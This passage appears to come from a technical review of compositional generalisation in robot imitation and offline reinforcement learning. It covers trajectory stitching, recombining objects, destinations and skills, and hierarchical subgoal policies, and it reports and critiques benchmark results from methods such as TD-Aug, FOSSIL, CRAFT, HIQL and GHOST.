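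CompDiffuser succeeded in every attempt in all three of Ghugare and colleagues' point mazes. In the giant OGBench mazes, where plain cloning scored zero, it reached 68% with a simple point, 65% with a four-legged robot and 67% with a humanoid. For the most part, it planned only the agent's position on the floor. When the four-legged robot's plan also included the positions and speeds of its joints, success in the giant maze fell from 65% to 28%. That is a concern for manipulation, where a plan has to cover the gripper, the mug and the cupboard door. CompDiffuser also needs someone to choose the number of pieces in a plan. The four-legged robot reached only 27% in the giant maze when it didn't replan along the way.

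Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, generate only the goals. Their method, TD-Aug, uses TD learning to train a model of the states that the blended policy β would eventually reach. During cloning, half of the goals are sampled from this model and half from the recorded trajectories. TD-Aug serves the same purpose as temporal goal augmentation, but it can join any number of trajectories and doesn't need clusters.

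In four OGBench point mazes, TD-Aug raised average success from 31% with plain cloning to 79%, compared with 50% for augmentation by clusters. In the giant maze, success rose from 0% to 54%. Most of the gain came from joining trajectories. When the model learned only from the later states of single trajectories, it generated plausible goals but none that required joining, and average success was 37%. With images of the maze, TD-Aug raised success from 29% to 56%.

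The manipulation results are closer to the mug problem. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues recorded trajectories in which a simulated arm moved one cube or pressed one button, then tested the arm on tasks that needed several such steps. Plain cloning succeeded 13% of the time and TD-Aug 52%. Cloning on the benchmark's original, longer recordings reached 44%, so stitching made up for the lack of long demonstrations. Most of the remaining failures were on harder tasks, with 84% success for two cubes but 31% for three. The policy received the goal as exact coordinates in these tests, and the paper leaves robots with many sensors and partial observability to future work.

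*NEEDLEWORK* (2026) works directly from images and tests whether one state can be reached from another, instead of measuring how close they are. One model proposes a short sequence of actions to get from a starting image to a target image, and a second model predicts whether those actions would succeed and in how many steps. The method uses the connections that pass this check to cut detours, join trajectories and recover useful parts of failed attempts. The check could reject a join that moves a mug through a closed cupboard door, if the second model has learned that the door would block it.

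## New combinations of objects, attributes and skills

Besides stitching together movements that follow one another, a policy may have to recombine the parts of a single task, such as the object, its colour, the destination and the action. The number of tasks grows much faster than the number of parts. With 10 objects, 8 destinations and 5 actions, there are 23 parts but 10 × 8 × 5 = 400 tasks, and an eleventh object would add 40 more tasks.

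A policy that learned the 23 parts could in principle do all 400 tasks after demonstrations of a small fraction of them. To do so, it has to represent the parts separately, so that what it learns about the dishwasher doesn't depend on which object went in. The effects of the parts also have to combine in a regular way, and each part has to occur in enough contexts for the policy to learn to distinguish its effect from those of the parts that usually accompany it.

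### When composition is guaranteed

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, worked out which unseen combinations follow from the seen ones. Their result is about classifiers that name the attributes of an image, not about policies, but it makes the requirements exact. They assume that an image x with attributes z₁, …, z_m has a probability proportional to

exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m))

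Each attribute contributes its own term E, and the terms add together. A term can be as complicated as necessary, but the term for "blue" cannot depend on whether the object is a mug or a bowl.

Now write each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each part that it contains. In the order red, blue, bowl, mug, a blue bowl is (0, 1, 1, 0). The blue mug is then a sum of three other combinations:

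blue mug = blue bowl − red bowl + red mug

(0, 1, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1)

Because the terms E add, the same sum gives the terms for the blue mug. Mahajan and colleagues proved that if a model of this form exactly matches the training combinations, it also matches every combination that such a sum can produce when its weights (here +1, −1 and +1) add up to 1. They also showed that the guarantee covers no other combinations.

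Training examples of only red mugs and blue bowls, as in the earlier test for systematicity, therefore do not determine how a model will handle a blue mug. Any difference between the two groups could be due to colour or shape. Adding red bowls separates the two effects. For the 400 tasks, the smallest sufficient set has 21 tasks: one base task, plus one for each of the other 9 objects, 7 destinations and 4 actions.

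Real tasks are less regular. A mug goes into a dishwasher upside down, so the right grip depends on both the object and the destination. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a guarantee that allows for such dependence, in models where hidden variables cause one another. The guarantee covers a new combination if, for each hidden variable, the values its direct causes can take together already occur under some training combination. If the grip depends on both object and destination, every object-destination pair must therefore appear in training.

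| Assumption about the 400 tasks | Fewest tasks to demonstrate |
|---|---|
| Parts act independently, and the model has already separated them | 10 |
| Parts add, and the model has to separate them using the data | 21 |
| One variable depends on object and destination together | 80 |
| No regularity | 400 |

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) adds the demanding assumption that training has already given each component of a model every input it will receive in the test. Without this or an equivalent constraint, the model cannot provably compose. In a robot, for example, the component that puts objects down receives the pose of the object in the gripper. If only bowls went into the sink during training, that component has never received the input for a mug held over the sink, even though training included both mugs and sinks.

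Including every part is much easier than meeting these conditions. A random sample of 80 of the 400 tasks would include all 23 parts about 99.9% of the time. But *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) notes that seeing every value of every factor may not be enough to recover how the factors combine.

### FOSSIL and feedback on mistakes

In *FOSSIL*, McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) tested behaviour cloning on combinations missing from the training data and asked whether flawed demonstrations could help if they came with feedback. They built BabyAI-XGen, a version of the grid world BabyAI that lets the experimenter choose which colours, shapes, locations and room layouts appear in training. The agent receives an instruction such as "pick up the blue key" and an image of the part of the grid in front of it, with cells behind it or behind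 walls blacked out. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick up or drop an object, or toggle one such as a door.

Each task has two training sets. The first has about 12,000 near-optimal demonstrations from a planning program. The second has about 4,000 of these and 8,000 flawed ones, in which a random action replaced the planner's with probability 0.5 or 0.75 and the planner then corrected any harm this caused. Every demonstration ends in success.

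A program with full access to the state of the grid supplies the feedback. It gives verbal feedback when the agent picks up a right or wrong object, or tries something impossible such as walking through a closed door. It can also give numerical rewards, with a share of a total of 1 for each completed subgoal and −0.01 for a failed action. Some versions of the policy also learn to predict the feedback their actions will receive.

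The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs. The goals in the colour–shape test are yellow balls, the only colour–shape combination missing from training. For the colour test, training contained nothing yellow, and for the location test, it contained no goals described as being on the left. The other tests use longer instructions, larger mazes and more obstacles.

| Demonstrations and feedback | Colour–shape | Colour | Location | Sequence | Layout | Obstacles |
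|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal only, no feedback | 16.9 | 13.5 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 70.3 | 82.2 |
| Flawed ones added, no feedback | 15.1 | 14.1 | 2.8 | 44.4 | 75.1 | 83.1 |
| With rewards | 69.6 | 68.0 | 19.7 | 69.8 | 80.6 | 87.3 |
| With rewards, predicted | 69.4 | 68.8 | 21.3 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
| With language | 68.0 | 66.5 | 13.8 | 59.1 | 80.9 | 88.3 |
| With language, predicted | 69.7 | 69.1 | 14.6 | 66.1 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
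| With both | 70.3 | 66.6 | 17.7 | 67.3 | 78.0 | 83.9 |
| With both, language predicted | 71.7 | 68.6 | 20.3 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 81.6 |

Feedback raised success on yellow balls from about 17% to about 70%, but success with the unseen location never got far above 20%. More data barely helped plain cloning. With a quarter of the optimal demonstrations, it succeeded 13.1% of the time on the colour–shape test. Doubling the data added 0.6 percentage points, and doubling it again added 3.3. With language feedback, the starting figure was 50.7%, and the same two doublings added 9.5 and 7.8 points. Increasing the network from about 10 million to about 90 million parameters did not help plain cloning much either.

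The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the feedback program also runs during the test, so an agent that picks up the wrong object finds out at once and can try another. The colour test gives some reason to suspect that this happened. An agent whose vision network has never processed anything yellow cannot recombine a known "yellow" with a known shape, yet success in that test was almost as high as for yellow balls. The agent may have used the feedback to search, or picked whichever object looked unfamiliar.

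When McCallum and colleagues ended an episode as soon as the agent picked up a wrong object, policies trained with feedback did about as well as before. This suggests that the policies don't rely on trial and error, but the check used only the kinds of task that occurred in training.

The same limitation applies to the test without feedback. The performance of policies trained on language feedback alone collapsed when that feedback was removed. A policy trained on both language feedback and rewards, which had also learned to predict the language, kept 70% to 80% of its performance, but it seems to have still received the rewards. It is unknown how any of these policies would do on yellow balls with no feedback.

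It is also unclear how much of the plain cloning baseline's low score of 17% is due to a failure to generalise. The same colour–shape scores appear, to the decimal, in a table that the paper describes as covering familiar kinds of task. If that description is right, the baseline had hardly learned the familiar tasks, and its generalisation gap may be close to zero.

### Policies that process each object separately

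A designer can also build the separation of parts into the network. A policy that receives the whole scene as one vector must learn separately how to handle each cube. An *entity-centric* policy receives a set with one entry per object, applies the same weights to each entry, and relates the entries through attention. It can therefore accept more objects than it was trained on.

*Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used such a policy to move cubes with a simulated arm. The policy learns by reinforcement from up to 3 million recorded steps, without collecting new data. A separate diffusion model, also entity-centric, proposes intermediate states to aim for. The system discards proposals that are unreachable according to its value estimates, keeps the remaining one closest to the final goal, and generates new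 proposals after a fixed number of steps.

A *factored* subgoal changes only a few objects. Suppose three cubes must move and the recordings contain every order of moving them. A network that predicts the average next subgoal will move each cube part of the way, to a state that is harder to reach and that no recording contains. A diffusion model can pick one of the possible next subgoals. With three cubes on the table, the diffusion model's subgoals moved 1.36 cubes on average in one environment and 1.04 in another. The subgoals of a network that predicted a single subgoal moved 2.96 and 2.82, although that network also processed each cube separately.

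Training always used three cubes. The next table gives success rates in percent for one to six cubes. The cloning method is also entity-centric. The first three methods received exact positions instead of images.

| Cubes | Factored subgoals | Same policy, no subgoals | Cloning | Factored subgoals, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 92.3 | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| 2 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
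| 3 (training) | 82.5 | 51.5 | 44.8 | 64.3 |
| 4 | 65.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 38.3 |
| 5 | 49.0 | 19.3 | 23.8 | 19.3 |
| 6 | 25.7 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 9.5 |

Factored subgoals helped at every number of cubes, but success still fell quickly beyond three. Each extra cube is another chance to fail, but if the cubes succeeded or failed independently, the 82.5% success rate with three would imply about 68% with six (0.825²). The actual rate was 25.7%, so extra cubes also made the others harder to place. In this test of productivity, the architecture let the policy handle more cubes but did not remove the limit.

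Results on stacking were more mixed. With two cubes, cloning beat the factored method by 88% to 70%, and with three, both reached 44%. In a variant with four cubes, cloning fell to 1.5% and the factored method to 29%. The factored method also needs a reliable way to find objects in images. A network learned to do this without labels, but the generated subgoals sometimes contained the same cube twice.

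### Repeating a familiar task in a new context

A robot that has opened a drawer with the window open should also be able to open the drawer with the window closed. Stitching alone doesn't provide this ability, because the recorded states with the window open may never connect to a state with it closed. *Compositional Transduction with Latent Analogies for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates what a task has to change from the context it can leave alone.

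Let d(x, g) be the smallest number of steps from state x to state g. They describe the task of getting from s to g by the difference

α(s, g)(x) = d(x, g) − d(x, s)

for every possible state x. Suppose s has the drawer closed, g has it open, and x has it half open. If opening it fully from x takes 3 steps and closing it takes 4, the difference is −1. As long as the window doesn't affect the drawer, the difference is −1 whether the window is open or closed. Kim and colleagues prove that the complete set of differences ignores irrelevant context and still contains enough information to act optimally, given the current state.

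A computer cannot store the difference d(x, g) − d(x, s) for every state x, so an inner product ϕ(x) · φ(g) of two learned encodings approximates d(x, g). The difference then becomes ϕ(x) · (φ(g) − φ(s)), and the vector φ(g) − φ(s) can encode the task.

The policy has to handle a context and a task that never occurred together. Suppose an action's value is 2 for opening the drawer in context A, 4 for opening it in context B, and 3 for closing it in A. If every value is one number for the context times one number for the task, the value for closing the drawer in B must be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. Compositional Transduction replaces the single numbers with short vectors and the multiplication with an inner product, for both values and policies.

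An earlier theorem limits the error on unseen pairs to the training error multiplied by κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴). κ is smaller when the training pairs cover the contexts and tasks better, M is the largest size of the quantity to predict, and σ is larger when the factors are less redundant. The theorem holds only if the true function has this product form. Even in a favourable case, with κ = 2 and M = σ = 1, the limit is 260 times the training error, so evidence of generalisation to unseen pairs has to come from experiments.

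On eight simulated manipulation tasks from OGBench, the method succeeded 56.3% of the time on average. A network with the same task codes but no product form succeeded 39.6% of the time, and goal-conditioned cloning succeeded 1.9% of the time. The largest gain was on a puzzle with a 4 × 4 grid of buttons, where success rose from 50% to 84%. With two cubes, another method did better, succeeding 60% of the time compared with 50%.

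A more direct test removed selected pairs of context and task from the data. In one, the recordings never showed the drawer being opened while the window was closed and both were unlocked. An agent can get round the gap by locking the window, opening the drawer and unlocking the window again, all of which the recordings cover. Kim and colleagues therefore counted direct solutions separately:

| Method | Drawer and window scene: direct / any route (%) | Button puzzle: direct / any route (%) |
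|---|---|---|
| Task codes without the product form | 48 / 86 | 66 / 95 |
| Compositional Transduction | 73 / 94 | 80 / 100 |

The two methods have similar ordinary success rates. Their direct rates differ more, although with only four training runs the margins of error are around 10 points. The method depends on a clean division between task and context. If an open window blocked the drawer, for example, the same code would no longer describe the task in both contexts.

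### Borrowing actions from other demonstrations

VLA models fail on new combinations partly because they infer the task from the scene, the vision shortcut described earlier. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) tested four publicly released models on six pick-and-place tasks from LIBERO's goal suite and five new pairings of the same objects and destinations. The models' average success rates ranged from 88.8% to 97.4% on the familiar pairings, but from 2.0% to 50.9% on the new ones. In many failures, the model got half of the task right. For example, when asked to put the wine bottle on the stove, π₀.₅ picked up the bottle but put it on the rack, as in a demonstration.

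Their remedy, CRAFT, creates training examples for combinations that nobody demonstrated. It treats "pick up the green cube" or "place on the red plate" as a skill, and works as follows:

1. Take an image from a demonstration, say of the gripper approaching the yellow cube, and change the instruction to "pick the green cube and place it on the red plate".
2. Compute a *skill code* from this image and the new instruction. It should represent "pick up the green cube".
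3. Find a demonstration in which the robot did pick up the green cube. Compute a *state code* from that demonstration's image alone.
4. Train the skill code so that, together with this state code, it predicts the action that the demonstrator took there.

CRAFT's policy never has to copy an action from one scene to another, where it might be wrong. If the new instruction changes only a later step, the original action remains correct and CRAFT uses it. For example, changing the plate doesn't affect the action while the robot is still reaching for the cube. An additional loss makes skill codes interchangeable between demonstrations of the same skill.

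The first benchmark has four cubes and four plates in matching colours. The demonstrations cover the four same-colour pairs, with 50 recordings of each, and the test uses the other 12 pairs. The second benchmark adds a button to press. It has cubes, plates and buttons in two colours each, and the demonstrations cover two of the eight combinations. The table gives success rates in percent on undemonstrated combinations, for the first benchmark and then the second.

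| Method | π₀.₅ | π₀ | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.4 / 0.7 | 2.8 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 1.1 |
| Limited updates to the vision-language part | 46.3 / 15.4 | 1.0 / 0.7 | 2.6 / 1.0 |
| Exaggerating the instruction's effect (Fang and colleagues) | 66.5 / 21.8 | 6.8 / 1.1 | 4.9 / 2.1 |
| Training and running skills one at a time | 25.7 / 5.8 | 12.7 / 0.3 | 13.1 / 2.0 |
| CRAFT | 84.2 / 62.6 | 64.3 / 40.7 | 72.1 / 31.9 |

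CRAFT also kept at least 94% success on the demonstrated combinations. On a real arm with π₀.₅, it succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at new combinations, compared with 9 of 60 for full fine-tuning. Both kinds of changed instruction mattered. In simulation, π₀.₅ reached 14.7% success with only the instructions that change the current skill, and 0.4% with only those that change a later step.

The scores may be somewhat high, because Yang and colleagues chose the best version of each policy by its success on the same combinations they report. But they did this for every method, and the gaps are mostly large. Success also varied widely between combinations. Putting the red cube on the green plate worked 90.7% of the time for π₀.₅ and 30.7% for GR00T N1.7.

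The benchmark tests how a policy handles unfamiliar states as well as new combinations. Each cube starts in the same quarter of the table as its matching plate, so demonstrators never had to carry a cube across the table. A policy that correctly follows a new instruction will therefore enter unfamiliar states. This may explain why running the skills one at a time did so poorly, since the policy no longer has to interpret a new combination but still has to place a cube from an unfamiliar position. CRAFT requires a fixed order of operations and a demonstration of every skill.

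### Choosing which combinations to demonstrate

The result of Mahajan and colleagues gives a simple rule for tasks with two factors. If a line joins the cube and plate in each demonstrated pair, the demonstrations cover a new pair when a path of lines connects its cube to its plate. Four same-colour pairs include every cube and every plate, but they form four separate lines and so cover no new pairs. Adding the red cube with the blue plate, the blue cube with the green plate, and the green cube with the yellow plate would connect everything, so seven demonstrated pairs would cover all 16.

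With extra pairs, the policy also needs the instruction to choose the right plate. In the same-colour demonstrations, the colour of the cube in the gripper already determines the plate, so the instruction is redundant, as it is in a scene with only one task. The real robot's behaviour fits this explanation. In one example, the fully fine-tuned policy picked up the blue cube as instructed, but took it to the blue plate instead of the green one.

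For the 400 tasks, changing one part at a time from a base task gives a sufficient but uneven set of 21. The base action appears in 17 of them, and seven of the eight destinations appear with only one object, so a network could learn to associate a destination such as the dishwasher with that object. Spreading out the combinations so that each destination appears with at least two objects requires a few more tasks but makes such associations less reliable.

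If an object and its destination interact physically, that pair should have its own demonstrations. Under the condition in *Learning by Analogy*, even many demonstrations of putting mugs in cupboards and bowls in dishwashers do not guarantee that a robot will use the upside-down grip that a mug needs in the dishwasher. Colour rarely changes how a robot should move, so combinations of colour and destination are safer to leave out of the demonstrations.

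It is unclear how well the path rule predicts the behaviour of robot policies. In the LIBERO goal suite's demonstrations, the wine bottle and the bowl both go on the cabinet, and the bowl also goes on the plate and the stove, so a path links the bottle to the plate and the stove. The cream cheese goes only into the bowl, so no path links it to any other destination. π₀.₅ succeeded 52% and 77% of the time on the two new tasks with the bottle, and 79%, 25% and 22% of the time on the three with the cheese. But π₀-FAST, a variant of π₀ that outputs actions as tokens, almost always failed with the bottle and put the cheese on the plate in 88% of attempts. Five tasks are too few to reject the rule, and these models also learned from other data. A proper test would train the same policy on different, equally sized sets of combinations, which Yang and colleagues did not do.

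## How dividing a task into subgoals is meant to help

Most of the policies described so far map an observation and a final goal directly to a motor command. A *hierarchical* policy first chooses a *subgoal*, an intermediate target such as "the gripper holds the mug". A robot that has never put a particular mug in a dishwasher may still succeed through subgoals it has reached many times.

### The two-level policy

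The high-level policy π_h(z | o, g) chooses a subgoal z from the observation and the final goal. The low-level policy π_ℓ(a | o, z) chooses actions from the observation and the subgoal, and usually doesn't receive the final goal. Together they form an ordinary goal-conditioned policy:

π(a | o, g) = Σ_z π_h(z | o, g) π_ℓ(a | o, z)

A *flat* policy chooses actions without first choosing a subgoal. In a hierarchical policy, behavioural cloning can train both levels from demonstrations, using the state k steps after time t as the subgoal. The high level learns to predict that state from the observation o_t and the final goal. The low level learns to predict the recorded action a_t with that state as its goal, which is hindsight relabelling restricted to nearby goals.

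An episode of the mug task might go as follows:

1. The mug is on the table. The high level receives the camera image and the goal "mug in the cupboard", and chooses the subgoal "gripper closed on the handle". The low level sends about 60 motor commands to get there.
2. From the new image, the high level chooses "mug in front of the open cupboard", and the low level carries the mug across.
3. The high level chooses "mug on the shelf, gripper open", and the low level puts the mug down.
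4. The high level chooses "gripper clear of the cupboard", and the low level withdraws the arm.

A *handover state* is the state in which one subgoal ends and the pursuit of the next begins. The simplest way to time the handover is to switch subgoals after a fixed number of steps. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu et al., 2019) gives the low level five steps for each subgoal. A fixed limit may change the subgoal while the gripper is still closing. The low level or a separate classifier can instead signal that the subgoal is complete, but if the signal is wrong, the arm moves to the cupboard without the mug.

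A system can also avoid the decision by choosing the subgoal again at short intervals. *GHOST* (Krishna, Eisner and colleagues, 2026) does this after every eight actions, or about half a second. Once the image shows the gripper closed on the mug, the predicted target should move to the shelf, and if the mug slips out, the target should move back. However, as *Hierarchical manipulation policies adapting to unseen objects and discovering sub goals* points out, the images just before and just after a change of subgoal are almost identical but require very different targets.

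### Short problems, reusable skills and less detail

The low-level policy solves short problems, which demonstrations cover well. Relabelling a 100-step trajectory gives 5,050 pairs of state and goal, of which only 955 have a goal within 10 steps. If the low-level policy is never given a goal more than 10 steps away, it only has to learn those 955.

Zhou and Kao (2025) observed in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* that recorded actions are also better examples for near goals than for far ones. Even during a detour, such as carrying the mug past the sink, each action is a good way to reach the next point on the path. This argument assumes that the high level chooses subgoals as close as those in training, and that the robot pursues each one from a familiar state. Subgoals also don't shorten the task, so an episode of 200 commands still has 200 chances for error.

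The same skill can also be used in many tasks. If there are 8 types of subgoal and a task is any sequence of 4, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible tasks, but the low level has only 8 skills to learn. It can grasp a mug without information about whether the cupboard or the sink comes next. This saving depends on each skill working after any of the 8, and each of the 64 ordered pairs may have its own kind of handover state, the state in which the first skill ends and the second must start. The high level doesn't automatically get the same saving, because it still has to produce the right sequence for tasks that no demonstration showed.

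The high level can ignore motor detail, so it can learn from recordings that don't include the agent's actions. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), a method for learning from fixed recordings, needs actions only for its low level. Removing the actions from 75% of the trajectories changed its scores on six tasks by between +1 and −15 points.

Having less detail to fit may also help an agent generalise to new scenes. After training on 1,000 computer-generated mazes, HIQL solved 87% of the training mazes and 78% of unseen ones, while a flat policy that also used value estimates solved 78% and 60%. HIQL's success rate was therefore 9 points lower on unseen mazes, and the flat policy's was 18 points lower, although HIQL's score on unseen mazes varied widely between training runs.

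This argument holds only if motor details do not affect which subgoal is right. If the robot has gripped the mug by its rim and the shelf is low, the best next subgoal may be to put the mug down and grip it again. A high level that receives no information about the grip cannot make that choice.

### Nearby targets and noisy values

Another argument applies to methods that estimate values. HIQL uses TD learning to estimate V(s, g), which is higher when state s is closer to goal g, and trains its policies to favour recorded actions that lead to states with higher values. When the goal is far away, one wrong move hardly changes the value, because the agent can correct it on the next step. Errors in the estimate tend to grow with distance, so they can hide the small difference in value between a good move and a bad one.

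Park and colleagues work this out for an agent on a line that moves one unit left or right at each step. The goal is T units to the right, and the true value is minus the distance. The estimate is

V̂(s, g) = V*(s, g) · (1 + σε)

where V* is the true value, ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for every pair of state and goal, and σ sets the size of the noise. A flat policy compares the estimates one step to the right and one step to the left. The true values differ by 2, while the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of σ√(2T² + 2). The flat policy therefore chooses the wrong direction with probability

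Φ( −√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A two-level policy first compares subgoals k units to either side, then compares single steps towards the chosen subgoal. Its probability of a wrong move is at most

Φ( −√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1)) ) + Φ( −√2 / (σ√(k² + 1)) )

The first term is the high level's chance of error, and the second is the low level's. With T = 100 and σ = 0.1, the flat policy errs 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. With subgoals 10 units away, each level errs about 8% of the time, so the total is at most 16%. The bound rises to 39% with subgoals 2 units away, because the high level's comparison is then nearly as noisy as the flat policy's. It also rises to 39% at 50 units, because the low level's comparison is then nearly that noisy.

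The noise in the formula is independent from state to state. A neural network usually makes similar errors in neighbouring states, and these errors partly cancel when a flat policy compares the states, so the formula may exaggerate the flat policy's disadvantage. Measurements in the computer-generated mazes still agree with the general argument. The value estimates became noisier with distance, and for goals at least 50 steps away in unseen mazes, the flat policy chose the correct action 47.5% of the time and HIQL 59.9%.

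HIQL's value estimates also assume that actions have predictable results. If a robot once dropped a mug and it happened to land upright on the shelf, the method would treat this as an outcome the robot can produce at will.

Zhou and Kao tested how much of HIQL's advantage comes from the clearer signal. They trained a flat policy with value comparisons for nearby subgoals instead of the distant goal. In a large maze with a simulated four-legged robot, this raised success from 16% to 55%, while HIQL reached 90%, so the clearer signal explains about half of the difference. Zhou and Kao attribute much of the rest to HIQL's low-level policy, which is trained on goals close enough that the recorded actions are good ones.

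### What a subgoal can be

The form of the subgoal determines what the high level can ask for. The table compares five forms in the mug task.

| Form | Example | How demonstrations supply it | What it can fail to express |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Coordinates of the arm, mug and door | Take a later state from the same trajectory | Which coordinates matter and which may vary |
| Learned code | A short list of numbers standing for that state | Train a network to compress later states | Any detail lost in the compression |
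| Sentence | "Pick up the mug" | A person or program describes each segment | Exact positions, angles and forces |
| Generated image | A picture of the gripper holding the mug | Train a network to predict a later camera image | Hidden objects and the force of a grip |
| 3D gripper position | Points on the gripper as it closes | Cut the trajectory where the gripper opens or closes | What should happen to the object, or a push without a grasp |

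Predicting a whole state is hard when the scene has many parts, although the factored subgoals described earlier help by changing only a few objects. HIQL can use either full states or codes taken from inside its value network as subgoals. Using codes instead of full states raised its score from 37 to 68 out of 100 on a simulated kitchen task, but lowered it from 56 to 39 in one very large maze. Zhou and Kao found that in the largest mazes, HIQL could not learn to predict full states, but its codes limited how well a low-level policy could act.

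*Generalization Through Imitation* (GTI; Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) combined predicted images with codes. The method learned from demonstrations of two kitchen tasks on a real arm. In one, the arm moved bread from the table into a bowl, then put the bowl in an oven. In the other, it moved bread from a covered container into the same bowl, then put the bowl on a plate. The test was whether the method could join the start of one task to the end of the other at the state they shared, with the bread in the bowl.

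The high level learned to predict the camera image a fixed number of steps ahead through a two-number code, and the low level learned to act on that code. When the robot ran, the high level drew codes at random without a final goal, so the robot sometimes moved the bowl to the oven and sometimes to the plate. The researchers collected these runs until they had 50 successes from each start, then trained a flat goal-conditioned policy on them. It succeeded in 80% of attempts from table to plate and 50% from container to oven. The same kind of flat policy, trained on the original demonstrations, failed every time. The hierarchy produced training data with the missing start-goal pairs, much as temporal goal augmentation does by relabelling.

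Predicting a later state also helped in a simulated test where the demonstrators had often paused at the crossing of two paths. Ordinary cloning copied the pause and never reached a goal, while the two-level policy moved on and reached one in 97% of runs. Generated images are still used as subgoals, for example in the recent robot model π₀.₇.

Codes can also be added and subtracted. In *Generalizing to New Tasks via One-Shot Compositional Subgoals* (Bian, Mendez and Hadfield, 2022), the agent receives a single reference trajectory, which shows the same tasks done in a different environment. The method, CASE, computes one code for everything the agent still has to do, and another for everything that remained after a chosen point in the reference. Subtracting the second from the first gives the subgoal. For example, if the agent still has to fetch an axe, cut down a tree and make bread, and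 only the tree and the bread remained at the chosen point, the difference represents fetching the axe. The chosen point is four steps past the point in the reference that matches the agent's own fraction of progress, and it moves forward at every step. Because the order in which codes are added doesn't change their sum, the code itself does not record that the axe has to come before the tree.

In a grid world that the agent could observe completely, CASE succeeded on 68.7% of unseen tasks on average, compared with 39.2% for an earlier method. Most of that difference came from the image of the final goal that CASE receives, rather than from subgoals, since giving the earlier method such an image raised its success to 64.7%. CASE's remaining advantage grew as the sequences of tasks became longer.

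A sentence can describe many states at once. For example, "the mug is in the cupboard" is true whichever shelf the mug is on. Jiang and colleagues tested whether stating subgoals in language also helps the low-level policy with unfamiliar subgoals. Their simulated agent pushed objects around until statements about the arrangement became true. It learned by reinforcement rather than from demonstrations, but it used a form of hindsight relabelling in which a program supplied statements that were true of the state reached.

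The test for systematicity excluded from training every instruction with "red" in its first half. The low level fulfilled 20.1 instructions per episode in training and 8.1 when tested only on these excluded instructions. When each sentence was replaced with a code that kept all its information but not its division into words, the low level fulfilled 7.5 in training and 0.8 in the test. When a random sample of instructions was held out instead, both versions did almost as well as in training. Sentences therefore gave partial systematicity. The high level had an easier problem, because it only had to choose from a list of 80 instructions suited to the tasks.

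### GHOST and gripper positions

GHOST takes its subgoals from the moments in a robot demonstration when the gripper opens or closes. Each target is the position of four points at that moment: the base of the gripper, its two fingertips and the centre of the grasp. The system predicts a target and a weight from each patch of the camera images, then picks one target at random according to the weights. Like the diffusion model for factored subgoals, it can therefore choose one possible target instead of averaging several. GHOST then marks the target in the camera images, and a diffusion policy receives the marked target instead of the instruction.

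Because a human hand also has fingertips and a grasping centre, the high level can train on videos of people as well. The low level trains only on robot data. Krishna and colleagues compared GHOST with a flat diffusion policy and with MimicPlay, a 2023 method whose subgoals are learned codes for the upcoming movement. They gave MimicPlay the same high-level network design as GHOST. The table gives success rates in percent over 30 attempts per task.

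| Task on a real robot | Flat policy | MimicPlay | GHOST, robot data only | GHOST with human videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate on table | 80.0 | 65.0 | 83.3 | 98.3 |
| Mug on table (new combination) | 13.3 | 28.3 | 55.0 | 63.3 |
| Folding a baby's onesie | 10.0 | 46.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Folding an unfamiliar onesie | 10.0 | 0.0 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| Hammering in a pin | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 70.0 |

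Subgoals made little difference to the short, familiar plate task but a large difference to folding, which takes five folds in a row. They also helped with the new combination, putting the mug on the table. The flat policy nearly always failed at this, even though the data contained enough information to work out the task if objects and destinations act independently. The robot demonstrations covered the plate on the table, the plate in a bin and the mug in the bin, and these pairs connect the mug to the table under the path rule described earlier.

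MimicPlay's results suggest that the form of the subgoal matters as much as having one. With similar networks, gripper positions did better than learned codes on every task. The comparison with the flat policy is harder to interpret because GHOST's high level also uses depth measurements and a pretrained image network. Krishna and colleagues report that the hierarchy still did much better than the flat policy with a small image network trained from scratch, so depth may explain part of the difference.

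An experiment with towels tested the reuse of skills more directly. The low level had learned to fold onesies and shirts but never towels. The robot succeeded about 40% of the time when the high level learned towel folding from human videos, and 90% of the time when it learned from a small set of robot demonstrations instead, with the low level unchanged. The folding skill therefore transferred to a new kind of object given better subgoals, and the main weakness was in choosing those subgoals. Gripper positions may still be poor subgoals for pouring or stirring, where much of the action happens without the gripper opening or closing.

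### Whether hierarchy itself deserves the credit

Subgoals also change how an agent gathers experience. An agent that heads for one place for ten steps covers more ground than one that picks each action at random. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested whether this explains the benefits of hierarchy on four navigation and pushing tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. Hierarchical agents did well on tasks where non-hierarchical ones made almost no progress.

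Nachum and colleagues then trained a flat agent on a mixture of its own experience and the hierarchical agent's, with value updates that used the rewards from several steps at a time. It roughly matched the hierarchical agent on three tasks and was slightly worse on the fourth. Two other flat agents explored much like a hierarchy, keeping to one behaviour for several steps before switching, and each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. They conclude that most of the hierarchy's benefit came from better exploration.

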